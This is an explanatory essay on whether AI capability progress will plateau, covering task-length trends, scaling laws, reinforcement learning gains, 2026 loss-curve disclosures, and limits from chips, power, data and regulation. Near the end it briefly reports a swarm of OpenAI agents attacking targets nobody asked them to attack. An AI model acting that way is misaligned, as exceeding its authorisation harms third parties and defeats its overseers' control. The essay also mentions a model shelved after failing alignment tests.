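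The reply assumes that new methods arrive on time and that each one helps as much as the last. Suppose each method gives four doublings over two years and then nothing more:

- If the next method always arrives just as the last runs out, task length doubles every six months for as long as this goes on.
- If each arrives two years late, the average doubling time is a year, with two-year plateaus in between.
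- If each arrives on time but gives half as many doublings as the last (4, 2, 1 and so on), the total never exceeds eight doublings, or 256 times the starting length.

A series of S-curves can therefore produce an exponential, a stop-start pattern or one large S-curve. The reply can also explain almost any record in hindsight, because a stall may be a gap between methods. It supports a forecast only if someone can name the next method and predict roughly when it will arrive.

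There is some evidence that progress does not depend on rare breakthroughs. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute a model needs to reach a fixed level at predicting text halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, accounted for only a little over a tenth of this gain in efficiency. Many smaller improvements made up the rest, and a steady supply of small improvements is less likely to stop suddenly. It could still dwindle if researchers have already made the easy ones.

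### Where the OECD's growth rules lead

In the OECD's slowing scenario, where each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, the doublings take 7, 9.1 and 11.8 months, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

$$t = 7 \times \frac{1.3^{\,n} - 1}{0.3}$$

Solving for *n* and doubling the starting length *n* times gives a power law, in which task length depends on time raised to the power 2.64 (log 2 / log 1.3). The same steps work for doublings that each take 10% less time than the last. In the table, *h*₀ is the starting length and *t* is in months.

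| Rule | Task length after *t* months | Months the next doubling takes | Growth after 1 year | Growth after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 30% longer | $h_0(1 + 0.3t/7)^{2.64}$ | 7 + 0.3*t* | 3.0 times | 29 times |
| Every doubling takes 7 months | $h_0 \times 2^{t/7}$ | 7 | 3.3 times | 380 times |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | $h_0(1 - 0.1t/7)^{-6.58}$ | 7 − 0.1*t* | 3.4 times | about 360,000 times |

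One rule leads to a gradual slowdown and another to a takeoff, but after a year the results are too close together for METR's measurements to distinguish.

Under the power law, each doubling takes longer than the last, 25 months after five years and 43 months after ten. This is asymptotic improvement only in the loose sense, because the curve has no ceiling.

The accelerating rule cannot hold for long. Its doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on, and this endless series adds up to a finite total:

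$$7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + \dots = \frac{7}{1 - 0.9} = 70 \text{ months}$$

Under this rule, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than six years. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, task length would become infinite in June 2031. Eleven days earlier, after 50 doublings, a model could complete tasks that would take a person about 290 billion years, roughly 20 times the age of the universe. The OECD avoids this absurd result by not extrapolating beyond one-month tasks, which the rule reaches after about 41 months. Acceleration can be real and very large, but the doublings have to slow down before month 70. That could happen after five doublings or after 30, and the formula can't be used to predict when.

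### The same progress on two charts

Whether progress seems to be speeding up depends partly on the units. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the ECI. If the ECI rose by 15 points every year, the horizon would double three times a year by that rule, so a one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. The same models' progress would appear as a straight line on a chart of the ECI and as a steepening curve on a chart of hours.

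The same progress can look like acceleration on a chart of hours and a slowdown on a chart of ECI points. Under the OECD's slowing rule, a one-hour horizon grows to 29 hours after five years and 121 after ten. The horizon therefore gains 28 hours in the first five years and 92 in the next five. On the ECI, those gains equal about 24 points and then about 10.

Inflection points have the same problem. Ge and colleagues got the date of June 2025 by fitting a logistic curve to values measured in hours. The same curve has no inflection point on a logarithmic scale, because its percentage growth falls from the start.

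No scale is obviously the right one, since even equal multiples of task length can represent unequal gains in ability. But Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's method doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the exponential trend is a finding rather than an assumption. Only a complete plateau, where new models can do nothing that the old ones could not, looks the same on every scale. The line is flat, provided the test still has tasks hard enough to show an improvement.

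### Could anyone have predicted earlier plateaus?

Airliner cruising speeds stopped rising without any warning in the earlier trend. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 180 knots, the DC-7 of 1953 at about 310 and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 500. The implied doubling time fell from about 22 years to about seven as jets replaced propellers, so progress was accelerating just before it stopped. If speeds had kept growing at their average rate from 1936 to 1958, airliners in 2026 would fly at almost 12,000 knots, some 20 times the speed of sound, whereas the Boeing 787 cruises at about 490 knots.

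Physics was a better guide to the plateau in airliner speed than the trend was. By the 1930s, engineers knew from wind tunnels about the drag near the speed of sound, which is about 575 knots at cruising height, so they could have named the speed at which further gains would become expensive. Even so, well-informed people backed faster airliners. The United States funded a supersonic airliner until 1971, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Airliners could fly faster than sound, but too few passengers would pay for the fuel, so predicting the plateau required knowledge of costs as well as drag.

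With antibiotics, the warning of a plateau was the rising effort needed for each discovery. Between 1943 and the mid-1950s, researchers found streptomycin, chloramphenicol, the tetracyclines, erythromycin and vancomycin, all by screening soil microbes. A chart of new drugs in 1955 would have shown a boom, even though laboratories were increasingly rediscovering molecules they already had. If one drug turns up in 1 of every 100 microbes and the next in 1 of every 100,000, finding the second takes a thousand times as much screening. By a common count, no major new class reached patients between the quinolones in 1962 and linezolid in 2000.

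AI has no known equivalent of the speed of sound, but Hobbs and colleagues identify a limit that would arrive around 2026. Developers had been increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold a year, and at that rate it would reach the total compute available for training. Its growth would then slow to that of the total, about fourfold a year, which suggests that gains from reasoning would slow rather than stop. The AI equivalent of the rediscovered molecules would be a rise in the compute needed for each further gain, which could appear while the best models were still improving quickly.

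## Are larger training runs still paying off?

Larger training runs still produce better models, but in 2024 and 2025 companies got more of their progress from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Those cheaper gains made pretraining look as if it had stalled. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic recorded steep falls in pretraining loss, which are hard to reconcile with a stall, although larger runs were only part of the reason for the falls.

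### What the scaling law predicts

The standard scaling law gives the pretraining loss, *L*, of a model with *N* parameters that learns from *D* tokens of data. (A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one.)

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The *N* term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the *D* term is the loss from having too little data. Both shrink as the model and its dataset grow, at rates set by the exponents *a* and *b*. *E* is the irreducible loss, which stays constant because it comes from the part of the text that no model could predict, such as the name a novelist picks for a minor character.

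Researchers estimate the scaling curve's constants by training many small models. Developers then risk a year of computing time on what the extrapolated curve predicts, according to the online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws*.

The best-known estimates come from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 put *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406, *B* at 411, *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28. They trained their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the table, each row after Chinchilla has ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the row above. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so each of these rows needs about 100 times the compute of the row above.

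| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 0.008 | 0.024 | 1.722 |

The first tenfold increase reduces loss by 0.12, the next by 0.06 and the last by 0.03. Each step removes about half of what is left above *E*, so loss approaches *E* but never reaches it. With only ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data, a developer reduces loss by 0.07, or about 4%. Adding parameters without data helps even less. Even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of at least 1.85.

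Scaling laws have therefore predicted diminishing returns from the start. If the latest large model improves on the last one by less than people hoped, it may still be on the predicted curve. If scaling had really hit a wall, the model's loss would be clearly above that curve.

Estimates of *E* vary. Researchers at Epoch AI re-analysed Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got 1.82, which cuts the gap between Chinchilla and the floor from 0.25 to 0.16. The floor also depends on the type of text, and is lower for computer code than for prose because code is more predictable.

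### Does a floor on loss put a ceiling on ability?

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand is a step in an argument where a wrong choice invalidates everything after it. If a model's chance of getting those tokens right rises from 10% to 90% and nothing else changes, its average loss falls by only about 0.002, but its chance of completing a proof with 20 such steps rises from practically zero to 12%.

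The OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 reasons similarly, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. They think of pretraining as compression. A model can predict unseen text well only if it has found structure in it, so a small improvement in loss can change the model's behaviour a lot.

This removes one reason to expect a ceiling on ability, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. The remaining loss could come mostly from trivia such as names and dates, in which case removing it would achieve little. People have also been unable to predict which abilities appear at which loss. OpenAI concedes that nobody could have predicted that models would become so good at mathematics and cybersecurity once the loss dropped below 0.8.

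*E* limits only how well a model can predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, whether or not a person would have written that answer, so it can raise ability without lowering the loss.

### The case that scaling had stalled

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's hopes and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that for a year the leading companies had been releasing surprisingly good small models but no dramatically better large ones.

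The idea spread quickly. By January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) was warning lawmakers that their rules for frontier AI assumed progress would come from a method that might be reaching its limits.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reported instead that Claude 3.5 Opus had finished training and performed about as well as expected for its size. It said Anthropic kept the model in-house and used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers. Anthropic's prices make this plausible. It charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous large model and $15 for Sonnet, so once Sonnet had most of 3.5 Opus's skill, Anthropic would have had little reason to sell 3.5 Opus.

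OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), made a fairer verdict possible by comparing pretraining losses with capability scores. The scores are on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

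| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and scored ten points more than GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run did improve the model. By the rule of thumb that five points are worth one doubling in task length, GPT-4.5 could handle tasks four times as long. But o1 had already gained 15 points without any improvement in loss. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve models, and a large model that didn't reason before answering looked weak by comparison.

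GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain it than GPT-4.5, so its lukewarm reception was not evidence that scaling was over. To continue the earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, a million times as many as GPT-2. Such a run, You estimates, would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve users and run experiments. Transformer concluded in October 2025 that this was a pause in pretraining rather than an end to it, and Epoch's researchers expected growth to resume with GPT-6.

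The losses of OpenAI's models fit a pause in pretraining progress. After reaching a loss of 0.876 with GPT-4.5, the company went back to weaker base models, and GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4's level. If OpenAI had reached a limit, it would have stayed at its best level. It gave up some of its pretraining progress because smaller models that reasoned were better value.

The most influential warning came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start his own company. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026) reports that he said gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off and the age of scaling was giving way to an age of "wonder and discovery". For about a year he looked right on both counts, since OpenAI's progress came from a new idea while its models' loss hardly fell, but loss began falling again in 2026.

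*On the Slow Death of Scaling*, an essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, makes a broader case. It argues that nobody really knows why models need so many parameters. Researchers can delete most of them after training with little harm, yet the model seems to need them while it learns, so understanding why might make training far more efficient. The essay also points to small models that had overtaken large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, outscored Falcon 180B, which was 22 times its size and only about a year older.

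Model size and the amount of data can't explain that result on their own. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, but the scaling law with Hoffmann's constants still gives Falcon the lower loss, 1.88 against Llama's 1.95. Better data and methods must have made up the difference. This is strong evidence that methods improve quickly, but weak evidence that size has stopped helping, because the two models differed in so many other ways.

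A better test compares models from the same period. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* did this and found that models trained with more compute scored higher, regardless of how much compute they used to answer. University lecture notes, also titled *Scaling Laws*, interpret Hooker's argument to mean that the easiest gains, from making models bigger and training them on more web text, are gone, and that progress has moved to better data, later training and longer reasoning. This interpretation fits both findings.

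### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added

OpenAI was working on the alternative, training models to reason, well before the press reported that scaling had hit a wall. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a research project called RLSlow. The training reinforces chains of written steps that end in a right answer, so over many problems the model gets better at choosing an approach, checking its work and recovering from mistakes.

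In mid-2025, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that reinforcement learning on language models had "finally worked". He added that the proof was conclusive only in mathematics and competitive programming, which leaves open whether the skill carries over to other work.

This could add a lot to models with nearly the same pretraining loss. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which by the five-point rule means it could handle tasks about 20 times as long. Anthropic's models showed a similar but smaller gain. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

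The exact sizes of these gains are somewhat doubtful. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that people write benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so the choice of tests may account for part of the jump around 2024. But when models can't write out any reasoning, their time horizons double only about once a year, compared with about every four months on METR's chart since 2023. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but taken at face value it would mean that about two of every three recent doublings depended on written reasoning.

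Longer reasoning has diminishing returns of its own. MIRI finds that scores stop rising once a model has written a certain number of tokens, and that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much compute per answer to get the same result. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much people will use the model. Suppose training costs $1 billion:

- If answering questions costs $10 million over the model's life, cutting training to $100 million raises that to $250 million. The total falls from about $1 billion to $350 million.
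- If answering costs $1 billion, the same cut raises it to $25 billion.

Larger training runs are therefore more worthwhile for models that will be used heavily. The same is true for models that will work on hard problems, because larger models gain more from each extra token of reasoning on long and difficult tasks.

### Has reinforcement learning started to slow?

Compute for reinforcement learning could grow so fast because it started small. Hobbs and colleagues expected that growth to slow around 2026, because reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold a year and total training compute only fourfold. At those rates, reinforcement learning's share of the total multiplies by 2.5 each year. A share of 10% would become 25% after one year and 63% after two, and would have to exceed 100% in the third. If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same number of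 points, slowing to fourfold growth would shrink the yearly gain by about 40%.

Overall progress hasn't slowed to match. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on the ECI to April 2024. Anthropic's models then began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, which is evidence against the acceleration being a temporary boost from reasoning models that is now wearing off. If it were, the leading models' progress should have begun slowing towards its earlier pace in 2026.

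The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 how the boost could still be temporary. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same more than a year later. No company has sped up twice, so both companies may have had the same gain from reinforcement learning at different times. If so, Anthropic's boost should fade too, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of its compute.

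METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, thinks most of that speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning most relevant to this dispute.

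The overall pace of progress can't show whether returns to reinforcement learning are falling either, because pretraining began to improve again in the same period. Reinforcement learning could be adding less than before while better base models make up the difference. A cleaner test would be another series of models like GPT-4o, o1 and o3, with roughly constant pretraining loss and increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning now added fewer points than it did in 2024, returns would be falling.

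### What the companies disclosed in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one unreleased model. Each loss can be converted into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token. That probability rose from 37% for GPT-3.5, whose loss was about 0.99, to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model behind the company's mathematical results. OpenAI expects more major new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

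OpenAI measured these losses on its internal code, so they can't be compared with Chinchilla's, and they are a better guide to programming than to other tasks. The test set was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. If a new tokeniser fits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by 11% even if the model is equally good. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could hide some improvement. The later fall is harder to explain by a change of tokeniser. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokeniser and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6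 Sol, so a second company has gone well below GPT-4's 0.91.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. It runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss than those before it and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

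Anthropic also revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern. Much of Anthropic's progress therefore came from using each operation better. In the scaling law, better methods and data change the constants, so the loss can fall while *N* and *D* stay the same. OpenAI credits its steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Falling losses are good evidence that pretraining still works, but much weaker evidence that size is the reason.

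### Stanford's AI100 panel on the limits of scaling

Stanford's AI100 study, published on 10 November 2026, is gloomier. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the study's expert panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but says it is running into limits on data and compute, which is moving the frontier towards reasoning. Constantin adds that the panel expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms and smaller models. Hooker was on the panel, and its diagnosis resembles the essay's.

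This describes 2024 and 2025 accurately, and Anthropic's modest training runs fit the forecast about algorithms. It describes 2026 less well, when pretraining became a major source of progress again. The panel could not have used the loss curves, because OpenAI published the first of them 12 days later. The panel is also mainly concerned with inputs. Data and compute could become scarce and expensive even while each extra unit improves models as much as the scaling law predicts.

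The panel does not forecast a plateau either. It writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

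## What could cap the inputs to AI progress?

Shortages of chips and electricity will probably slow the growth of compute between 2028 and the early 2030s. They would not stop it, so slower improvement seems more likely than a plateau. Voters, courts and the companies themselves could act sooner, but most of their actions so far have only delayed a model by weeks or moved a data centre to another county.

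### Why the inputs have to keep growing

Compute has diminishing returns under the scaling law, so it has to keep multiplying just to hold progress steady. Research has diminishing returns too, since each discovery tends to take more people and experiments than the last.

The table's estimates are all by Epoch AI, and most come from its *Trends in AI* (2026). The figure for the world's total stock of chips comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the power projection comes from *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned.

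| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5 times |
| Cost of training it | 3.5 times |
| Length of the training run | 1.4 times |
| Computing power of all the world's AI chips | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Power demand of frontier AI (projected) | 2.1 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times |

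Training compute has grown faster than the world's stock of chips, and it cannot do so indefinitely. Part of the gap comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a company planning an 18-month run would do better to wait nine months and then train for nine. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute drops from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless companies add chips faster.

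Growth in training compute may already have slowed. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest a year later, when the trend implied a run five times bigger. Companies disclose little, so a bigger run may have gone unreported. But 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* also finds that pretraining has scaled up more slowly recently.

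*AI in 2030* concluded that the trends could last until the end of the decade. The largest models would then use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The study found no compelling reason why this could not happen. Evidence from 2026 suggests that chip supply could become a limit sooner than it seemed when the study was published, and that data could become one later.

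### Electricity

Epoch AI projected that AI data centres would use between 1% and a little over 2% of the world's electricity by 2030. The world can supply that, but companies want to use much of it in the United States. 80,000 Hours calculates that even if AI chip sales only stay at current levels, the chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would bring that to 40%.

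OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that figure kept tripling each year, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average consumption of the whole United States. The company expects slower growth. It internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which implies growth of roughly 2.5 times a year.

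Companies can ease the electricity shortage. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times the usual price, enough to finance power plants that ordinary customers could not justify. They can also split a training run between several sites with spare power. New plants still take years to build and need permits and skilled workers, so electricity is more likely to slow growth from about 2028 than to set a fixed limit.

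### Chips

The chip limit is harder to overcome by spending more. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. For years AI could take a growing share of TSMC's most advanced production from mobile phones, but it now has about half. Once that share doubles, AI chip production could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

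80,000 Hours estimates that, even with ASML working at full capacity, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3). That would be a steep drop from tripling every year, but still slightly faster than chips' old pace of doubling every two years.

The leading companies can increase their compute faster than the rest of the industry for a while by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's supply. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would require spending on chips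 and data centres to increase about 2.7-fold a year, after accounting for improvements in chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of the world economy.

The supply of computing power already shows signs of strain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), Omdia analyst Vlad Galabov told a conference in April that the price of renting Nvidia chips had risen about 48% in recent months, which he blamed on shortages of power, memory and manufacturing capacity. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* Chips that are serving customers can't be used for training, so a shortage can slow research even while the total number of chips is growing fast.

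TSMC has spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment in five years, and could spend far more if AI earns trillions. Better engineering also gets more out of the same compute. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Only a war over Taiwan could cut the supply of new chips almost to nothing, and even then companies could keep training with the chips they had.

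### Training data

Epoch AI, as cited by Longterm Wiki, estimates that the stock of good public text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The range is wide partly because developers choose how much text to use per parameter. Datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, and at that rate they would go from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 300 trillion in 2027.

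The scaling law gives a similar date. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. The compute *C* that makes good use of *D* tokens is therefore:

$$C \approx 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

Training a model on the full stock of 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 54 times Grok 4's total. If compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would reach that size around the start of 2028. A model with 1,000 times Grok 4's compute would need about 1,300 trillion tokens, more than four times the stock.

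Synthetic data, which models write themselves, is the main way around the limit on text. A developer can set a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that a computer confirms are right, and train the next model on them. That model solves harder problems and so supplies harder examples. Without the check, the next model would also train on wrong solutions. The checked solutions can be better training material than web pages because they include every step of the reasoning. Producing them takes compute, so the supply of training data comes to depend partly on the supply of chips.

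Images, video and recordings of people using software add a great deal of training data beyond text. They should help with perception, and weak perception still holds agents back, but it is less clear that a billion hours of video would teach a model to reason better.

The predicted data shortage has not shown up in results so far. Pretraining losses fell steeply in 2026, the first year of the predicted window. Data on long, messy work, such as how a year-long project went and why, is still scarce. Nobody can check that kind of work quickly, and some of the data may take years to collect because the outcomes take years to arrive. For such tasks, data could be the tightest limit.

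### Construction time

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no one builds anything bigger, the largest single site will have grown a little over twofold a year, far less than the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Companies would have to link several sites to make up the difference.

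Companies have already ordered or started building most of the computing capacity that will be running in 2028, so compute should keep growing quickly until then even if they lose enthusiasm. The delay between ordering capacity and using it also means that a company surprised by a shortage in 2028 could not fix it before 2030.

### Does AI have to sustain itself by 2030?

80,000 Hours uses these limits to argue that AI progress will reach a turning point by around 2030. Progress comes from compute and research, both of which need exponentially growing inputs, and neither can grow at its present rate much beyond that date. By then, either AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion and does enough of the research to make up for the shortage of human researchers, or progress slows markedly.

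The premise about people is sound. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and at that pace it would employ nearly a million in 2035. The premise about compute is well supported, but its timing is uncertain. ASML's limit is an estimate of what the company could do under its current plans, and several trillion dollars of revenue would change those plans, so a slowdown could plausibly start in 2028 or in 2033.

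How much progress would slow depends on how much of it comes from better methods. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year and that better methods have made each unit of compute three times as effective each year, so effective compute has grown twelvefold a year. The table applies slower growth rates to both compute and methods.

| Case | Growth in compute | Gain from methods | Time to make two years' progress at today's pace |
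|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 4 times | 3 times | 2 years |
| Chips limit compute | 1.5 times | 3 times | 3.3 years |
| Research also runs at half speed | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 5.2 years |

The last row matters because methods depend partly on compute. Researchers find them by running experiments, so a shortage of chips would slow that work too. However, most of Anthropic's 2026 models improved with fairly small training runs, which suggests that methods can contribute more to progress than the argument implies.

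The weak point is the "either/or", because AI could speed research up only modestly. To cancel out the slowdown in the second row, the gain from methods would have to rise from three times to eight times a year, which means research moving nearly twice as fast. If AI sped research up by a quarter or a half, progress would slow, but less than the table implies. Even in the last row, AI improves at almost 40% of the recent rate, which is far from a plateau. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending on them stopped rising. On this argument, the present pace is unlikely to continue through the 2030s unless AI does much of the work, but many outcomes between takeoff and stagnation remain possible.

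### Could people choose to slow AI down?

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the industry on nearly all of them. Local bans mostly move construction, because a developer can build in a county that allows it or in another country. Data centres take two years to build, so even a cancelled project would hardly affect training before late 2028. Statewide or national restrictions would matter more, because they would tighten the limit on electricity just as it began to constrain AI development.

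In a much more ambitious lawsuit filed nine days later, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Such an order could cause a plateau at the frontier for as long as it lasted, or at least until developers elsewhere caught up. But the court seems unlikely to grant it, because doing so would require a very broad reading of California's law on unfair business practices.

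Companies have themselves held back models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Withholding a model delays public use but does not undo the capability, and the developer can still use the model to help build the next one.

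ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also distinguishes release delays from limits on inputs. It adds that release delays might slow Chinese developers, who are six or seven months behind the Americans and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. Limits on compute slow capability gains, but by less than people might expect. If compute grows fivefold a year, a company that gives up half its compute falls about five months behind where it would have been.

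Calls for restraint have come even from within the AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry had to slow its gains in capability. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits, but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

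Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, but continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, so a one-time delay of six weeks amounts to roughly a third of a doubling. Outsiders can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that new Claude models kept reaching customers throughout the autumn.

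A delay repeated with each new model could do more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly inadequate, and simple arithmetic supports him. If each generation takes six months and depends wholly on the one before, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 7%, and a 90-day wait by a third. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models would keep working during the wait, but it would grow as AI took over more of the research.

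Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a different measure, under which developers would agree not to push pretraining loss below a common limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. He did not specify an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

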